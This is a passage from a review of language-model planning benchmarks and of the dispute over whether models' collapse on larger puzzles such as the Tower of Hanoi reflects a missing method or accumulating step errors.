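This leaves o4-mini with about 75% on one-day problems and 84% on week-long ones, so guessing explains little of the gap between them. More likely, the one-day problems are harder because they require converting between time zones and counting hours, while the week-long ones mostly require counting whole days. Ding and colleagues found frequent time-zone errors in all the strongest models.

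The project's structure also affected accuracy, with models doing best when the three tasks had to follow one another and worse when the two people could work at the same time. Ding and colleagues deliberately fixed the number of people and tasks so that the difficulty wouldn't come mainly from the number of possible combinations. TCP therefore can't show where accuracy falls as projects grow, but it does test skills that NaturalPlan's calendar task leaves out.

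### Schedules with 30 to 120 activities

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses much larger problems. It takes 1,132 problems from collections that industrial scheduling researchers have used for years and restates them in ordinary language. The problems include assigning factory jobs to machines, scheduling projects with limited resources, drawing up university timetables and assigning nurses to shifts.

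A program checked whether each schedule was feasible, meaning it broke no hard rule. GPT-5.5 did best of the 13 models, with 55.9% of its schedules feasible, and the average was 15.2%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 29.5%, although it solved 98.4% of NaturalPlan's trip problems and 93.0% of its calendar problems in La Malfa and colleagues' tests.

The project problems show most clearly how size matters. Each activity takes a set time and uses shared resources such as workers, and some activities must finish before others start. In the "several modes" version, the solver also chooses how to carry out each activity, for example quickly with many workers or slowly with few. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for these shares of the problems:

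| Activities | One mode | Several modes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 82% |
| 20 | – | 57% |
| 30 | 57% | 31% |
| 60 | 23% | – |
| 90 or 120 | 4% | – |

The table also shows that adding another kind of decision, the choice of a mode, lowered the solve rate for problems with 30 activities from 57% to 31%.

The one-mode projects have no deadline, so doing one activity at a time in a permitted order always gives a feasible schedule. The decline on these problems therefore can't come from feasible schedules becoming hard to find. But the prompt also asks for the shortest possible schedule, so a model tries to overlap activities and must then track every resource at every moment. If GPT-5.5 made mistakes at a constant rate per activity, its 57% with 30 activities would imply about 32% with 60 and 15% for the largest group. The actual scores were lower, so its error rate per activity also rose.

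Feasible schedules weren't always good. Over the whole set, GPT-5.5's median feasible schedule was 10.5% worse than the best known, but the mean was 741% worse, so a few must have been extremely poor.

### How much of the drop comes from wording?

The SCHEDBench scores above come from versions of the problems with themed names, varied phrasing and shuffled conditions. Sharma and Sharma also tested 470 of the problems in plain wording, with the conditions in their original order. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 84.0% of these, compared with 61.5% of the same problems with varied wording.

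The effect was largest on the one-mode projects. GPT-5.5 solved 82 of 100 in plain wording and 20 of the same 100 in varied wording. If half of this sample had 90 or more activities, as in the full set, GPT-5.5 solved at least 64% of those large projects in plain wording. In varied wording, it solved 4% of the large projects in the full set.

So the size at which GPT-5.5 fails depends heavily on how someone describes the problem. The table shows a steep decline for large problems with hundreds of conditions in a jumbled order. A project manager might well write such a description, but a test of size alone would not also jumble the conditions.

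GPT-5.4 solved only 3.7% of the full set. Sharma and Sharma used each model's default settings and told the models to output only the schedule, without written reasoning, tools or code. When they let GPT-5.4 write a program to find the schedule, its score rose from 8.5% to 39.6% on the 470 problems with varied wording, and from 0% to 100% on the factory problems. These results are consistent with the earlier suspicion that GPT-5.4 reasons very little at some settings.

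The results on one group of nurse-rostering problems look suspicious. Nine of the 13 models, from GPT-5.5 down to the much weaker Llama 3.3, solved exactly 12 of the 18 medium problems, and no model solved more. GPT-5.5 solved none of the 18 hard problems, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 solved three. Such a sharp limit, shared by strong and weak models, could easily come from the problems or the checking program, so someone should read the failed schedules before treating it as a limit on planning ability.

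### Do models fail beyond ten constraints?

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark, contains 150 travel tasks set in five European cities. A traveller wants to see certain sights and eat at certain restaurants, many of which admit people only at set times. In one Berlin example, a museum starts its tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00 and closes at 18:00. A thorough visit takes at least four hours, so the traveller has to take the 14:00 tour and fit the rest of the day around it.

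GPT-5.2 did best of the ten models, producing feasible plans for 32.67% of the tasks when it received the information as text and 19.33% when it received screenshots of web pages. Five people with graduate-level education averaged 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks, so most of the tasks are possible for a careful person.

The average over the ten models fell quickly as the number of hard constraints, such as entry times and minimum visit lengths, rose:

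| Hard constraints | Feasible plans, text version |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a limit on planning at about ten constraints. GPT-5.2's performance fell at the same point but less severely, from over 40% with up to nine constraints to 13.5% with ten or eleven.

Ten constraints can't be a general limit, though. In NaturalPlan's visiting task, each friend adds a time window, a minimum visit length and a journey. By WorldTravel's way of counting, a day with ten friends has about 30 constraints and an average problem has about 16, yet GPT-5 solved around 80% of the visiting problems. NaturalPlan lets the visitor leave people out, which makes some problems easier. Still, scores on the two tests differ so much at the same number of constraints that the number alone can't explain WorldTravel's low scores.

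Other features of the tasks probably matter more. Wang and colleagues closed off time slots until many tasks had only one valid plan. Missing a museum slot may force a wait of an hour or more, whereas the visitor in NaturalPlan's visiting task can usually arrive at any time within a friend's window. Models met the conditions on entry times and opening hours less often than any other kind of condition.

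The number of fixed entry times also predicts difficulty poorly. GPT-5.2 solved 36.67% of the 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times, slightly more than its average over the whole set. With so few tasks the difference could be chance, but the result is no evidence that these tasks are harder. Giving GPT-5.2 a list of all the entry times, opening hours and travel times for these 30 tasks left its score unchanged, so finding the information was not its main problem.

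### Several meetings and private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests the scheduling of several meetings that share people, and adds a second difficulty by making each calendar private. Five AI assistants each manage one person's calendar of 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, each with three participants, and the assistants exchange messages to agree on a time. They may move existing appointments, but doing so carries a penalty.

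If the calendars were empty, five meetings could occupy five different slots in 524,160 ways. Zou and colleagues measure tightness by using a solver to count the arrangements that fit the existing appointments, then dividing that number by 524,160. This measure is unnecessary for a benchmark of single meetings, but it could be used in any test of several meetings.

Over 90 tasks, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of the meetings they took part in. A simple fixed procedure scheduled all of them. Every participant sends one assistant the penalty for using each slot, and that assistant picks the lowest-penalty slot that works for everyone. The models couldn't copy this procedure because their instructions forbade them to share all their penalties, so the privacy rules explain part of the gap between 93% and 100%.

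The models differed more in the quality of their schedules. When moving some appointments carried a higher penalty than moving others, GPT-5.4 Mini incurred an average of 1.49 units of avoidable penalty per task, compared with 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick. Both scheduled about 77% of their meetings, so a benchmark that counts only whether a meeting took place would have given the two models nearly equal scores.

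CalBench uses a single group size, so it can't show how accuracy changes as more people join. Because the assistants work in mixed teams, a model's score also depends on its partners. The results show that coordinating with others is a separate skill from finding a slot when all the calendars are visible. The generator in *MASBench* (2026), a similar test, varies how full each calendar is, from 30% to 60%, while NaturalPlan's generator barely varies this.

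### Countdown and generators with adjustable difficulty

A fixed test of any size may eventually saturate, so some researchers publish a method for generating problems instead. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025) proposes one for a number game called Countdown. The player gets a list of numbers and a target. Each move combines two of the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and replaces them with the result.

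*LLM-First Search* (2025), a paper on search with language models, gives the example of making 10 from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One solution is 5 + 4 = 9, then 3 − 2 = 1, then 9 + 1 = 10, then 1 × 10 = 10. In planning terms, the state is the set of remaining numbers, and each action changes which actions are possible next, so Countdown is closer to classical planning than to NaturalPlan's scheduling.

A generator can make a problem larger by adding a number to the list. Two numbers can be combined in up to six ways, because the order matters for subtraction and division. The number of possible sequences that use the whole list is therefore

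6·(n choose 2) × 6·(n−1 choose 2) × … × 6·(2 choose 2)

which grows very quickly:

| Numbers in the list | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 108 |
| 4 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 233,280 |
| 7 | about 2.6 billion |

An easy way to guarantee that a problem has a solution is to apply random moves to the list and use the result as the target. There are so many possible problems that a model can't have memorised them all, and a program can check any answer.

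But more numbers don't always make a problem harder. With seven numbers and a target below 100, many of the 2.6 billion sequences may reach the target, and a player needs only one. Katz and colleagues prove that Countdown is NP-complete, but that result only covers the worst cases. To make problems of known difficulty, a generator also has to control the target, or a solver has to measure how much search each problem takes.

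Katz and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives are inadequate. Travel tasks are loosely defined and hard to formalise and check. Competition domains are well defined, but their designers chose them to expose the weaknesses of conventional planning programs, and language models may have different weaknesses.

Both objections have some support. NaturalPlan doesn't state how to count travel days, and TravelPlanner enforces eight rules that its prompt omits. But these are faults in particular benchmarks, and stating the missing rules would remove most of the vagueness. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that checks NaturalPlan's trips. The objection to competition domains fits Corrêa and colleagues' results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planning programs overall only because of two domains that suit language models.

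Countdown is an imperfect test of planning because a model can fail through bad arithmetic. Its scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can arrange a holiday.

The best evidence from Countdown about narrow tests is a comparison with the 24 Game, an older puzzle in which a player makes 24 from four numbers. The 24 Game is Countdown with the list length and the target held fixed. Katz and colleagues report that the new Countdown problems are extremely challenging for planning methods based on language models, unlike the 24 Game. The rules are the same and only the range of problems changes, so the drop shows directly that success on the narrow version did not carry over.

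*PlanningBench*, the set of generated planning problems on which GPT-5.4 scored 63.17%, also has adjustable difficulty, so researchers can make harder problems as models improve. Anyone who reports a score from such a generator needs to report the difficulty setting too.

### Which tests extend NaturalPlan?

A test shows directly whether NaturalPlan's scores extrapolate only if it takes something NaturalPlan varies, such as the number of people, beyond NaturalPlan's limits and leaves the rest of the task alone. None of these tests does quite that:

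| Test | What it takes further | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Calendar | people and days, varied together | buffers and other rules |
| Travelling salesman problems | cities, up to 13 | finding the shortest route |
| TCP | days, up to 7 | linked tasks, time zones |
| SCHEDBench | number of things to schedule | shared machines and workers |
| WorldTravel | little | fixed entry times, prices |
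| CalBench | number of meetings | private calendars, moving appointments |
| Countdown | nothing | arithmetic, chains of actions |

BA-Calendar is the test most similar to NaturalPlan's calendar task, and its results suggest that calendar scores fall gradually when both people and days increase. The best reasoning models of early 2025 still solved most of its problems. Scores drop most sharply on SCHEDBench and WorldTravel, which have the least in common with NaturalPlan's calendar task.

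Newer models have already closed some of these gaps. GPT-5.2 solved almost twice as many WorldTravel tasks as GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. On SCHEDBench, GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the factory problems, including all of the hardest group, while most other models solved fewer than 10%. The BA-Calendar and TCP scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would very probably do much better.

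These tests all use their own problems, though extending NaturalPlan's generator would be fairly simple. The calendar task leaves out 20 of the 30 combinations of people and days within its own limits, so adding 100 problems for each missing combination would make 2,000 new ones. For trips, the generator could draw 11 to 20 cities, state the rule for travel days in the prompt, and shuffle the order of the cities in each flight pair. If Gemini 3 Flash still solved about 98% of those trips, its NaturalPlan score would have been a good guide to its performance on longer trips.

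## Does failure on larger problems show that a model cannot plan?

Suppose Gemini 3 Flash kept its 98% accuracy on trips of up to ten cities but solved none with twenty. It might never have had a general method for planning trips, only shortcuts that work on small ones. Or it might have a sound method but make occasional mistakes, which are more likely to occur in longer problems because there are more steps. The drop in accuracy can't show which explanation is correct, because either could produce it.

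Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose a test of whether a model follows an algorithm or matches patterns. They expect a model that follows an algorithm to lose accuracy gradually as problems grow, and one that matches patterns to collapse abruptly, contradict itself between steps and transfer poorly from one kind of puzzle to another. The first part of this test doesn't work.

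### How small slips add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the plan, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a model that uses the same method for every plan completes a 10-step plan 90% of the time, a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan almost never.

The drop looks sharper still in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the plan:

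| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

Utsho and colleagues give the same formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, which weakens their test. They also define the collapse point as the problem size at which accuracy falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a point. Their finding that gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others is better evidence of narrow habits.

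Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the plan length H at which a model's success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors at each step are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. On a benchmark of ten-step plans, the models with 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy per step would score 99.0% and 99.9%, so they would look almost equal, although one can handle plans ten times as long at the same success rate.

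### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a collapse of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

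The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program simulated every move, and one illegal move made the answer a failure.

Models without reasoning training matched or outperformed reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

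Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The paper blamed the design of the experiments for the failures.

The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models got zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings.

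Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long to write out, but the collapse came at seven to nine disks, where a list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 5,100 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move. Answers to the largest puzzles did exceed the limit, since the list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The revised version leaves out everything above 12 disks.

Lawsen therefore suggested that models stop early by choice, and quoted one model's output that gave the length of the answer as the reason. This may explain some failures, but probably not most, because a model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require.

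Another objection was that the Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find than a valid one, while the checking program accepted any valid plan. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

### What survived the re-tests

The River Crossing result has held up poorly. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models in Apple's study had failed with three pairs.

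A boat that holds four people makes the river-crossing puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each pair stays together, so nobody breaks the rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where this pattern doesn't work and few solutions exist. How tightly the puzzle was constrained mattered more than its size, as it does for conventional search programs.

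The Tower of Hanoi result held up when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into short stretches. Gemini had to write only a few moves at a time, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. However, all 255 moves of the eight-disk solution still had to be right, so slips could add up. Starting partway through may also be harder, because the model has to work out where in the solution it is.

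Utsho and colleagues (2026) report that collapses persist across nine puzzles in a set of models that includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But length alone doesn't make the newer models fail, as GPT-5's 1,729-action elevator plan shows.

### Failing with the method in hand

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same problem sizes. This surprised the researchers, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one. But if the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and failed because they made mistakes while carrying out the steps, giving them the method wouldn't help. The algorithm for Checker Jumping offered little help anyway, because it is a general search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so the model still has to find the right moves.

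Two later experiments tested execution by itself. In one, which required no planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total of their numbers. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but without written reasoning, its chance of making no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. The Qwen3 reasoning models they tested didn't have this problem.

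In a version where models had to add up all the numbers in one answer, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate were constant across steps, their accuracy per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a version of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't fit. The prompt included a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the researchers asked for more moves.

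They found that a constant error rate fits such results badly. In their model, small errors in how a language model weighs the earlier text build up until one of them changes the output. The formula has a noise level r and a number of directions in which the output can go wrong. With two directions, the accuracy over c moves is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of Apple's five-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. If "nearly all" means 98%, the two kinds of error predict very different results for larger puzzles:

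| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 61% |
| 7 | 127 | 92% | 21% |
| 8 | 255 | 85% | 6% |

Accumulating errors can explain Claude's collapse without any change of method, whereas a constant error rate can't. This doesn't prove that Raju and Netrapalli have found the cause, since other explanations in which errors become more frequent would give a similar curve.

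Some evidence does point to a change of method. Shojaee and colleagues note that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle. A model that applied the standard method in the same way to both would be equally likely to fail in the first 50 moves. Claude may have worked less carefully because the puzzle was longer, or approached it differently.

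Raju and Netrapalli found something similar in ordinary addition. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted when the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. They suspect Gemini had been switching between procedures.

### A million moves without a mistake

If slips cause the failures on larger problems, catching the slips should prevent those failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work. Their system used fairly small models without reasoning training to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

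Each call to a model produced a single move from the current position. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes, and discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting. If a model is right with probability p and has only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each call is 99% accurate and mistakes are independent, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four would give a 99% chance.

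The result shows that a system built from such models isn't necessarily limited by their failure at eight disks. But it provides little evidence about whether the models can plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps.

### Writing a program instead

A model can also avoid listing every move by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens.

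Shojaee and colleagues object that tools change what the test measures. They compare the puzzles to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answers, wants to know what they understand. They also point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair criticism of Lawsen's test, since a model could recall the famous Tower of Hanoi program without being able to devise one. A new puzzle with different rules would be a better test.

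On NaturalPlan, a program isn't always evidence of a general method either. Like DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini sometimes wrote a program that only printed a finished itinerary, so it would print the same route even if someone added an eleventh city. Amonkar and colleagues found two such programs among the ten correct trip programs they read.

DeepSeek-R1 produced more than twice as much reasoning when writing a Python program as when writing a plan, because it still searched for the answer itself instead of writing a general program to do the search.

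It is harder to skip the search when a conventional planner works from the model's PDDL description of the puzzle. For 20 disks, the description needs only a few hundred facts about which disk can sit on what, while the plan has over a million moves. The description the model writes therefore grows much more slowly than the plan.

When La Malfa and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, its solve rate rose from 73% to 91%. On Blocksworld, the planner made no difference on problems of up to eight actions and raised the solve rate by seven percentage points on problems of 10 to 12 actions. Those are still short plans, so the Blocksworld result is weak evidence about large problems.

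A planner can also lower a model's score. On Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. The planner was the same kind of program in each case, so the losses probably came from faulty descriptions of the puzzle given to the planner.

### Any size, or the sizes people meet?

There is a good argument for requiring a method that works at any size. Someone who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi can still solve it with an extra disk. A model that succeeds only at familiar sizes may be relying on remembered examples, and users get no warning of the size at which it will fail. Conventional planners can also run out of time or memory on large problems, but they don't normally return an illegal plan.

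But most people would also fail this standard if it were applied strictly. Few could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, and a mistake wouldn't show that they didn't understand the puzzle. People can notice and correct their mistakes, however, so it is reasonable to ask whether a model can too. In 2024, o1-preview repaired most of its failed longer Blocksworld plans when a program pointed out the errors, but it hadn't found those errors on its own.

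Others judge models by the problems people actually have, and so think the Tower of Hanoi collapse matters little in practice. Holidays rarely include 20 cities, and most of the real networks that Rameshkumar and colleagues measured were within the range the models could handle. For longer tasks, people can have the model write a program.

Slips still matter to users, because a travel plan with an impossible flight can't be followed, whether the model lacked a planning method or misread one line.

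The two sides are partly answering different questions. A collapse at eight disks is strong evidence that the model will fail at that size when working alone in text, but much weaker evidence that its success at five disks came from something other than reasoning.

### Telling a missing method from a limited budget

More informative experiments would give the model different resources for the same problem. If a model has a sound method but too little room to apply it, its accuracy should rise when it gets a larger token budget or a program that tracks the current state. If it has no such method, these resources should help little.

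Researchers can also ask for one move at a time from positions throughout a large puzzle, without supplying the strategy. A model that usually picks the right move from any position has most of the ability it needs to solve the puzzle, and voting among repeated answers could correct its occasional errors. Voting would not help if the model consistently picks wrong moves.

The type of mistake the model made first also helps explain its failure. In *LEAD* (2026), a study of long tasks, the model must write both its move and the resulting position, so readers can distinguish a wrong move from a correct move whose result the model recorded wrongly. Only a wrong move suggests a faulty strategy, and even then the model may have chosen it because it lost track of the position earlier.

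Output limits would be a weak explanation for failures on NaturalPlan's trips, because even a 20-city itinerary contains only 19 flights. Finding that short answer may still take a great deal of reasoning. Researchers could test a model on two sets of 20-city trips, one where each city has a single onward flight and one with many dead ends. If the model solved the first set and failed the second, the length of the itinerary would not be the problem. Researchers could then raise the token budget on the second set to see whether the model had run out of tokens or didn't know how to search.
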